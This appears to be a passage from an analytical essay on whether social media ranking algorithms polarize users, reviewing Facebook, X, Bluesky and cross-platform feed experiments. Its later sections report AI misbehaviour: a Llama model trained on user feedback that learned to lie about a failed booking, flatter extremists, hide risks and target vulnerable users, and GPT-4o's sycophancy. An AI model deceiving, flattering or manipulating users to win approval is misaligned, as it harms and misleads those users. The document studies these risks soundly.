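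The most serious dispute concerns the control group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Meta was therefore altering the control group's feed during the experiment, and that feed probably limited misinformation more than Facebook's ordinary feed did.

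Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate how much difference this made. They counted views of news from more than a thousand outlets, which an independent rating service had graded for accuracy. From Election Day until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 percent lower than at other times in the year studied.

The chronological-feed experiment found that the ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. We can roughly correct this figure for the emergency measures. If the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's amount by 24 percent, it would have been about 78 without them (59 divided by 0.76). Ordinary ranking would then still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological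 feed, but the gap would have been about 22 percent instead of 41.

This correction may be too large, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured covers only about seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks. It may also be too small, because false stories about the election may have surged in those weeks and hidden part of the effect of Meta's measures. Some measures also seem to have worked before the election. Another of the project's papers, on how posts spread, found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before Election Day, according to Iyer's summary.

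It is less clear how the emergency measures affected the polarization results, because Bagchi and colleagues measured the reliability of news, not users' attitudes. If the measures also made the ranked feed less inflammatory, the chronological-feed experiment compared two fairly mild feeds and may have understated the effect of ordinary ranking. This is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, where both groups had ranked feeds with the same measures in place, and even less of one for the deactivation experiment. Meta restored the deactivated accounts on November 4, so measures it took after the election can't explain why leaving had so little effect, although earlier ones might have contributed.

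*Science* published the critique in September 2024, along with an editorial about it and a reply from the original researchers. The editorial said the emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The researchers had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm during the study period, but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, Courthouse News reported.

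The academics had registered their analyses in advance, but Meta didn't have to register changes to its algorithm. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures, so nobody outside the company can work out what the control group's feed would have looked like without them. Repeating the experiment in an ordinary year would again need Meta's permission.

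## Field experiments since 2023 on X, Bluesky and other platforms

Since 2023, outside researchers have experimented on feeds without a platform's permission. They have paid people to change a setting on X, rearranged feeds with browser extensions, and written their own rankings for Bluesky, a smaller network that allows this. Some of these experiments have found small political effects where Meta's feed experiments found none.

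### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier and colleagues ran two experiments on this choice at once. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person normally used, and paid them to use a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 1,206 on the chronological feed.

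The researchers compared people who switched feeds, either from chronological to ranked or from ranked to chronological, with people who started on the same feed and kept it. The 2020 chronological-feed experiment on Facebook could test only the switch away from ranking, because its participants already had ranked feeds.

The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations. In the four rows about opinions, positive numbers mean more conservative answers. All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are.

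| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Views on the investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

About 25 percent of the people who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

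A small sample probably does not explain the lack of change after switching ranking off, because that experiment was three times as large as the one that switched ranking on. Judging by the published p-value, the 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on all opinions combined is roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the estimate would have been near −0.12.

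This asymmetry is a reason to doubt some of Meta's null results, because removing ranking years later would not reveal a lasting change that began when people first used a ranked feed. But on this evidence, the argument doesn't extend to affective polarization, which didn't change when ranking was switched on either.

### Why switching back changed little

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because of the accounts people followed. At the end of the experiment, about 12 percent of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8 percent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for accounts run by conservative political activists. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one made no comparable change to the accounts they followed.

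Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that together post 200 times a day. Through the ranked feed, she finds and follows three activists who each post 20 times a day. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, the activists will account for 60 of its 260 daily posts, or 23 percent.

Feed content fits this explanation. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher for people who had switched to ranking than for people who hadn't, though the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 participants supplied feed data at the end, and probably about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed.

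The ranking changed whose posts appeared in feeds more than it changed the feeds' political balance. It raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 percent and the share of liberal posts by about 1 point. News organizations' share fell from 27 to 11 percent, while political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 percent.

Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups of people who had chosen their own starting feeds, and inferred from the comparison that the effect lasts. Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. The 1,206 users who started on the chronological feed had rejected X's default. On average they were slightly older and better educated than the others, used X more often, and relied on it more for serious news.

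The researchers checked whether such differences could explain the asymmetry. Reweighting each group to resemble the other made little difference. People who had actually chosen the chronological feed reacted differently from the rest, but people whose background only made them likely to choose it did not. Traits the survey didn't measure, such as a strong wish to control what one reads, could still explain the asymmetry. Someone who has avoided a ranked feed for that reason might react to it unusually strongly or be unusually willing to follow new accounts.

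A better test would randomly assign new users to a ranked or unranked feed, then switch half of each group to the other feed after a few months. It would show whether ranking affects people who haven't already opted out of it, and whether the effect lasts after they stop using the ranked feed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only the hostile and antidemocratic political content in X's ranked feed. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025. During the summer before the 2024 presidential election, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party,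 support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile and antidemocratic if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about 11 percent of the average participant's feed.

Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days, and then the researchers altered some of the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved these posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, they added more such posts, taken from other participants' feeds and matched to the reader's politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered ranked feed.

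The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer of the posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more, but the survey after the experiment detected no difference in emotions. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

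The effects on warmth were about the same size, although the feeds changed by different amounts. One group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the other saw only 23 percent more. Adding hostile posts may therefore have a stronger effect than removing them, which would support Nyhan and colleagues' worry that Meta had tested only reductions in like-minded content. But the confidence intervals are wide, and the added posts all came from the reader's own side, while the removed posts came from both sides.

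This experiment tests the effect of hostile posts, not of X's algorithm. All participants began with a feed that X had ranked, and none got a chronological one. To calculate the effect of X's ranking, we would also need to know how many more hostile posts it shows people than a chronological feed does.

In Milli and colleagues' 2023 data, out-group hostility was about a fifth more common among the political tweets in ranked feeds than among those in chronological feeds. This is close to the 23 percent increase that Piccardi and colleagues produced. As a rough guess, switching on X's ranking should therefore lower people's feeling-thermometer ratings of the other party by around 2 degrees. Gauthier and colleagues looked for this general kind of change and found none.

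The findings may conflict because the two teams defined hostile posts differently, or because Gauthier and colleagues measured feelings about both parties together with partisanship, which rarely changes in seven weeks. X's ranking also showed people more entertainment, which may have offset some of the hostility. A shift that appears after one week may also have faded by the seventh.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reshared posts. Hostile and antidemocratic posts also got no more engagement than milder political posts. Political posts overall got more engagement than other posts, so a ranker that favors political posts for this reason would still show people more hostility.

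### Purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders write the program that orders a user's feed. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans on the platform and gave each one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One used an engagement-based ranking modeled on those of the large platforms, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to constructive posts.

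The newest-first feed included posts from across Bluesky, whereas the usual chronological baseline includes only posts from accounts the participant follows. The comparison therefore shows the effect of ranking on a sample of posts from the whole platform, rather than on posts from accounts the participant chose.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more afterward. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports a 57.3 percent increase in political posts after the election, so the 80 percent figure may apply only to outrage.

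Much of the toxicity came from posts that were popular across Bluesky rather than posts selected by the feed's model of the individual reader. At the peak, 15.8 percent of posts from outside people's own networks were toxic, compared with 10.0 percent of posts from inside them. A ranking can therefore make a feed more toxic just by showing everyone what is popular.

People with the engagement-based feed thought there was more animosity between the parties than people with the newest-first feed did, especially after the election. Contrary to what the researchers expected, they also rated toxic political posts as less acceptable to other people, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the paper's models, newest-first users overestimated other people's tolerance by about 2 points and engagement-feed users underestimated it by about 3, so neither group was far off. Brady suggests that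 toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed also thought they saw less toxic and political content than the other group did. When a feed changes what it shows, people's impressions of what they have seen don't always change to match.

The experiment measured how extreme people's views were by asking about abortion, immigration, gun control, the environment, taxes and health insurance. On a 100-point scale, people with the engagement-based feed were 0.46 points more extreme than people with the newest-first feed before the election and 0.37 points more extreme afterward. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out an average increase of more than about 1.8 points. This eight-week experiment is the most direct test of extremity among the newer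 ones.

The researchers also detected no overall change in how often people posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. People with the engagement-based feed didn't log in more often either, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day and interact with something three times a week. These rules make it hard to tell whether the ranking would have kept people on the platform, as commercial rankings are meant to do.

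The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. These results are encouraging for people who want to replace engagement-based ranking, but Bluesky's users lean left, and the platform was growing very fast during the study, with newcomers expressing more outrage than established users.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

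The largest of the newer experiments began as a competition to design better feeds. Jonathan Stray, of the Berkeley research center that Russell co-founded, and his colleagues selected three entries and added two rankings of their own. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to apply the five rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit. The study covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including 2,729 in a control group who saw the platforms' usual rankings.

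The experiment ran for about six months from September 2024, but the final survey was in January, so the attitude results reflect roughly three to four months of altered feeds. The table shows each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations, and on minutes of active use per day. An asterisk marks a significant effect on polarization at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Facebook | X | Reddit |
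|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Favored posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
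| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | | −0.027* | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The differences between rankings are too uncertain to show which one reduced polarization most, but all five estimates are in the direction of less polarization. The pooled reduction in the index, 0.027 standard deviations, included a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, from an average of about 40. On its own, that fall is just short of statistical significance at the usual level (95 percent confidence interval roughly −3.0 to +0.1). The index result is significant at that level, but wouldn't be after a strict correction for the study's ten main outcomes.

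Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, which makes the two results look more similar than they are. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party. In Stray and colleagues' larger experiment, people seem to have become a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own, by about the same amount, so the comparable change is probably less than 1 degree.

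The published estimates of time use for all five rankings combined are almost identical to the paper's separate estimates for the two "bridging" rankings alone, which suggests a reporting error. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. On their computers, people averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X, so even these small changes amount to around 5 percent. The researchers don't know why use of X rose.

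The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, knowledge of the news, support for political violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Trust in people in general rose slightly. Participants reported fewer good experiences on the platforms relative to bad ones, a drop of 0.038 standard deviations, mainly among people whose feeds had added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Some ways of making people less hostile may therefore make a feed less pleasant.

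This experiment has no chronological group, so it doesn't show that the usual rankings had made anyone more hostile. Adding news from reliable outlets might reduce hostility just as much in a chronological feed. The result does suggest that some rankings are less polarizing than the platforms' own.

### Direction and extremity

The table compares the main results of the four experiments.

| Experiment | Treatment | Baseline | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
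|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on | Chronological feed | 7 weeks | Policy and news opinions | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| | | | | Partisanship and affective polarization | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched off | X's ranked feed | 7 weeks | Both of the above | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | X's ranked feed | 7 days | Warmth toward the other party | +2.1 degrees |
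| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | X's ranked feed | 7 days | Warmth toward the other party | −2.5 degrees |
| Brady and colleagues | Engagement-based ranking | Newest posts first | 8 weeks | Issue extremity | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Usual ranked feeds | 3–4 months | Affective polarization | −0.027 SD |

The largest effect in standard deviations is a shift of opinion in one political direction, which does not necessarily make people more extreme or move them further apart. For example, if two voters at −1 and +1 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right) both move half a point to the right, they end up at −0.5 and +1.5. Their average opinion has changed, but they are still 2 points apart and still an average of 1 point from the middle. If only the right-wing voter moves, they end up 2.5 points apart, and their average distance from the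 middle rises to 1.25.

The results from X look more like the second case. Republicans and Independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' opinions hardly moved. If that pattern is real, ranking pushed the parties further apart on these questions without changing how people felt about either party. But the sample was too small to test the difference between groups reliably. Also, an Independent who starts on the left may become more moderate by moving right.

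Either way, the shift does not fit Russell's explanation well. If ranking made people extreme because extreme people are easier to predict, it should push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. X's ranking did favor activists from each reader's own side, which fits that idea. But it also increased conservatives' share of the political posts that Democrats saw, from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, and Democrats' opinions changed little. A simpler explanation is that the feed contained more posts from one side, and these persuaded some people who were open to that side's arguments.

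The topics on which opinion shifted are closer to what Russell had in mind. He worried about the future of NATO, and X's ranking moved opinion in Russia's favor during a European war. Gauthier and colleagues stress that the effects depend on the platform, the period and the preferences of the platform's owner. A ranking with a different slant might have moved opinion the other way, or not at all.

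### What small effects could add up to

An effect on X users is smaller when averaged over a whole country. Suppose a fifth of adults used X as actively as Gauthier and colleagues' participants, and ranking made each of them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Zelensky positively. The share of all adults who view him positively would then fall by about 1.5 points, a small change that could still matter in a close vote. Three-quarters of the participants were already using the ranked feed, so most of any such shift would have happened by 2023.

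Effects could also build up over time. Adding hostile posts lowered the warmth ratings of Piccardi and colleagues' participants by 2.48 degrees in a week. If each further week had the same effect and nothing faded, someone who started at 50 degrees would reach zero in about 20 weeks, which is hard to believe. If half of the accumulated effect faded every week, the total would level off at about 5 degrees (2.48 divided by 0.5). Nobody has measured how fast the effect fades, because the final survey was the day after the experiment ended.

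Stray and colleagues' results hint that the effects level off, since months of altered feeds produced no larger effect than a single week did in the smaller study, although the treatments differed. Stray and colleagues suspect that their effects had already settled by the final survey, because users usually adjust to a change in ranking within about three months. Yet *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray's summary of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". Both statements can be true only if the compounding comes from something other than the same person seeing the same feed for longer.

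The summary suggests three reasons a platform could get a bigger effect than the experiment did. First, the extension worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. If a participant did half of her scrolling on a phone, and the effect grew in proportion to the share of scrolling that was altered, altering all of it would double the effect from 1.5 degrees to 3. Second, people who became less hostile might share less hostile material with others. Third, journalists and politicians might change what they post once a different style began to spread, as Clementson expects.

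The same reasoning applies to rankings that favor hostility, but the evidence is mixed on whether seeing more or less hostility changes what users post themselves. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, participants' own posts became less toxic. On Bluesky, a feed with much more outrage produced no significant change in what people posted, liked or shared over two months.

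## What the example shows about the incentives of AI agents

Russell used the social media story to make a point about machines far more capable than any feed algorithm. How much we can learn about those machines from the story depends on which of three things happened.

The weakest reading of the example, the proxy reading, is that platforms maximized clicks, replies and viewing time, which turned out to differ from what people wanted. The side-effect reading adds that ranking changed people, but that the software would have ranked posts the same way even if people hadn't changed. The strategy reading, which is Russell's, is that the software learned to change people *because* changed people clicked more. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering.

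The proxy reading has good support. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study liked the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for them less than the newest ones. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note that many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, and argue that companies' incentives are not the only cause. Because people's preferences are inconsistent, even a well-meaning company can go wrong by treating what they do as what they want. But all of this could happen without users changing, just as someone can eat too many biscuits and regret it while their tastes stay the same.

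### Telling a side effect from a strategy

The side-effect and strategy readings can describe the same feed and the same harm. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering distinguishes them by whether training would have produced the same policy if recommendations could not affect anyone's preferences.

The table applies this test to a recommender that plans ahead and is choosing between a provocative post, which hardens readers' views, and the best alternative. The numbers are clicks per 1,000 showings and are invented for illustration.

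| Case | Clicks now, provocative post | Clicks now, alternative | Later clicks from hardened views | Choice if views can't change | Choice if views can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation pays now | 30 | 22 | 0 | Provocative | Provocative |
| Provocation pays only later | 18 | 22 | 50 | Alternative | Provocative |
| Provocation pays now and later | 30 | 22 | 50 | Provocative | Provocative |

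Only the middle case fits the interpretation that the system is acting strategically. In the last case, the system benefits from hardening people's views, but it would have shown them the same post even without that benefit. Real feeds may often resemble the last case, since a hostile post can draw angry replies within minutes.

In the discussion under zdgroff's question about Russell's evidence, a commenter called SamClarke questioned whether the distinction matters. He argued that training selects whichever model scores best, so if changing users is a good way to score, it is irrelevant whether the model does so "intentionally". Another commenter, reallyeli, agreed to drop the word but still wanted to know whether the best explanation of why that model scored best involved changing users' preferences.

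The remedy depends on the case. Shortening the system's horizon would remove the reason for provocation in the middle case but not in the other two, where a company would have to stop rewarding the immediate response to provocative posts. The distinction also matters for prediction, because a better planner would find more opportunities like the middle case.

A platform can't hold its users' tastes fixed, but it could approximate the test. It could train a recommender on a simulation fitted to real users' histories, train it again with the simulated users' tastes held fixed, and compare the two policies. Or it could give random groups of people a myopic and a planning version of the feed and compare their choices on the same test posts. YouTube's 2019 home-page trial had two such groups, but the published results cover only engagement.

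### An explanation without planning

The main rival to Russell's explanation is that a model simply predicts what each person will respond to now, without any strategy. People respond to conflict, including conflict they would rather not have seen, and posters notice what does well and write more of it.

Narayanan defends much of this account in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He objects to blaming either users ("People on Twitter are too negative") or software ("The Twitter algorithm rewards negativity") alone, because he thinks the harms emerge from the two together. One of his examples is online ads featuring earwax or toenail fungus. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the ad software counts that as a success and does not account for everyone who recoiled. These clicks can explain why such ads succeed without any gradual change in what people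 like.

In their essay on feedback loops, Stray and colleagues break the process into three links. What people engage with affects what the feed shows them, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The algorithm determines only the first link. They found some evidence for all three links, but the effects tended to be small or to depend on context, and studies had measured the links too differently for the results to be combined into evidence of one loop.

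When each link in the loop is weak, the loop amplifies changes very little. As a rough illustration, suppose a one-unit change at any point in the loop causes a 0.3-unit change at the next. After passing through all three links, a one-unit change returns as 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 units, so endless repetition adds less than 3 percent to the original change. If each link were 0.9, the change would return as 0.73 units and eventually grow to 3.7 times its original size. Stray and colleagues point out that averages can hide a few people for whom the links are strong.

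They also report that strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with content from the other side, which complicates Russell's premise about predictability. A person who becomes more extreme may therefore click on a wider range of political posts, though perhaps for predictable reasons.

Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity also fits this rival account better than Russell's. Showing people less borderline nudity raised their engagement over three weeks, which suggests that showing them more had been a prediction error rather than a profitable strategy.

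The rival explanation also matches how most feeds worked. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) of Google Research write that "most practical recommenders of any import" optimize for individual users over the short term. They consider this a serious mistake and want systems that plan for the long term. If companies take that advice, as YouTube has begun to, the rival explanation will fit future feeds less well than past ones.

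Nobody has tested the rival account as a whole either. Researchers have not measured how much posters across an entire platform adapted to ranking, and companies' own A/B tests could have selected feeds that changed users without any program planning to change them. The rival account is still the better explanation of the evidence so far, because it uses only parts that researchers have observed.

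### Russell's case and his later statements

Russell's argument about incentives doesn't depend on this history. In the same 2021 discussion, a commenter called nora said that if people's preferences are malleable in the way Russell describes, and recommenders are strong enough to detect that, then the pressure to change people is strong. She thought both conditions probably held. One can accept her reasoning and still doubt that recommenders were strong enough by 2019.

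Others who worry about recommenders have separated the two questions. Vendrov and Nixon called for work on aligning recommender systems in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and listed political radicalization among the side effects of existing systems. After a reader objected, they added a note in October 2021 conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative" but that their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

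Russell has been less consistent. His most careful statement is his written testimony for a US Senate hearing in July 2023 (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders learn to manipulate users into being more predictable. He based the link between extremity and predictability on "common sense", and wrote that "one would expect" polarization to follow. The only source he cited for the manipulation was his own 2022 paper with Carroll and others, which uses a simulation that assumes predictable users are worth more.

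Later in the same testimony he wrote, without the earlier qualifications, that recommenders "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". That December, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a Senate forum that manipulation by recommenders "that gradually modify people's preferences and personalities" was among the existing risks that researchers had studied extensively. By then, the first results from Meta's election experiments, also published in 2023, had shown no detectable change in polarization. A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, overstated the 2022 simulation study, reporting that it had "revealed" that certain recommender systems try to manipulate people's preferences, beliefs and mood.

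Russell's complaint about access to data holds up better. He told the Senate that company secrecy made large-scale experiments on this hypothesis impossible. That was too sweeping, because Meta had already let academics help design its experiments, and outsiders have since run others with browser extensions. But none of those experiments measured whether ranking made people more predictable, and platforms are by far the best placed to find out.

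He has also acknowledged a difficulty that better data would not remove. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that we can't simply forbid a system to change people's preferences, since even reading the Financial Times changes them. We can't wait for users to object either, because someone whom a feed has turned into a neo-fascist, he said, believes his earlier views were deluded.

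### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbots offer a more direct test of the strategy reading, because researchers can retrain an openly available model and observe what it learns. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round, Llama talked with simulated users, a second language model decided how those users would rate Llama's answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

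In most of the conversations, the model learned to please users without changing what they wanted.

| Conversation | Behavior that training rewarded | Effect on the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouraging a harmful wish | Pleased |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user's views, however extreme | Pleased |
| Booking a trip, after a hidden error | Saying that the booking had succeeded | Deceived |
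| Booking a trip, after a hidden error | Suggesting that the trip was a bad idea | Plans possibly changed |
| Advice on a risky action | Leaving out the dangers | Choice changed, then pleased |

The last row comes closest to Russell's mechanism. The user is undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The researchers simulated users who have a good experience if they do it, which can lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to play down the risks, and a much larger share of users then took the harmful action. The model could thus earn a reward by changing what the user did next.

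Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that harmful choices make people happier, at least for a while. An undecided person might also like encouragement immediately, in which case the model would have learned to give it even without higher ratings later. Retraining the model with later ratings that don't depend on the user's choice would show whether those ratings mattered. One simulated smoker's choice is also very different from a lasting change in someone's politics.

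Another experiment shows why average effects can be misleading. The researchers made only 2 percent of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. These users already wanted the encouragement, so the model was targeting them rather than changing them. A system that changed people could target them in the same way. If it affected only 2 percent of users, each of them would have to move by 6 standard deviations to shift the average by 0.12 standard deviations, the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out on Facebook.

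Attempts to prevent the behavior sometimes changed its form. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about the failed booking and more often tried to talk the user out of the trip, because influencing the user now earned more reward than deception. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

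On Russell's account, manipulation should also get worse when a system plans further ahead. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, the researchers saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but these experiments do not yet support the prediction.

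All the users here were simulated. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. Those people came away with false beliefs, but that isn't evidence that the models gave them new preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

A well-documented case from ChatGPT supports the proxy reading. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

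The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but its scores looked good and people in a small A/B test liked it, so the company released it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

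The A/B test shows that users were pleased. OpenAI did not report measuring whether their beliefs or wishes had changed, and a few days would have been a short time to detect a change. Encouraging someone's anger could certainly change their beliefs or wishes. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that effects which look limited in one conversation can build up over time and across populations. The GPT-4o episode neither confirms nor refutes this, and it gives no sign that training favored flattery because of its later effects on people.

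OpenAI's proposed remedy may make the strategy reading more likely to apply. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help with flattery that people tire of. But if some people come to depend on the flattery, they will keep reporting that they are satisfied, and training on long-term satisfaction would then reward the system for making people dependent.

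### From feeds to more capable agents

Two of Russell's lessons apply to other AI systems. First, optimizing a measurable stand-in for what people want can produce results they don't want. Twitter's ranking algorithm, which sorted posts, and the updated GPT-4o, which wrote text, both showed this. Second, a system rewarded for people's later responses may earn more reward by changing what they want, and the mathematics behind this is the same whether or not the system is a feed.

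Evidence from feeds is a poor guide to whether a more capable system would act on that incentive. A feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot can write for one person, respond to her hesitation and, if it has a memory, return to the subject next week. The small effects in most feed experiments are therefore little reassurance about chatbots. But a more capable system is also better at giving people what they already want, and it gains from changing them only if doing so brings in more reward than satisfying their existing wants.

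Who rates a model's answers during training also matters. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't tailor its behavior to that person's weaknesses. Training on user feedback removes this protection, because the rater is then the person the model is talking to.

Russell closes with an invitation to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm" could do, reasoning that if crude software has already brought back fascism, clever software must be capable of worse. The evidence doesn't show that crude software brought back fascism, so it can't support that extrapolation. The argument about incentives is still a reason to test new systems, but it isn't a lesson from a disaster that has already happened.

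In his July 2023 testimony, Russell went from discussing feeds to discussing systems that might preempt human interference, acquire resources or deceive people about their intentions. The feed studies offer no evidence about these behaviors. A ranker that sorts posts has no opportunity to resist being switched off, so claims about such behavior need to be tested on systems that do.

In December Russell also said that language models pose a different risk of manipulation from social media, because they may pick up human goals, including persuasion, from the text they imitate. That may be a further risk, but he overstated the difference, because the incentive he described in feeds also applies to a chatbot once a company trains it on its users' approval. Developers can check for this incentive before release by retraining the chatbot on simulated users whose preferences stay fixed and seeing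 whether its answers change.
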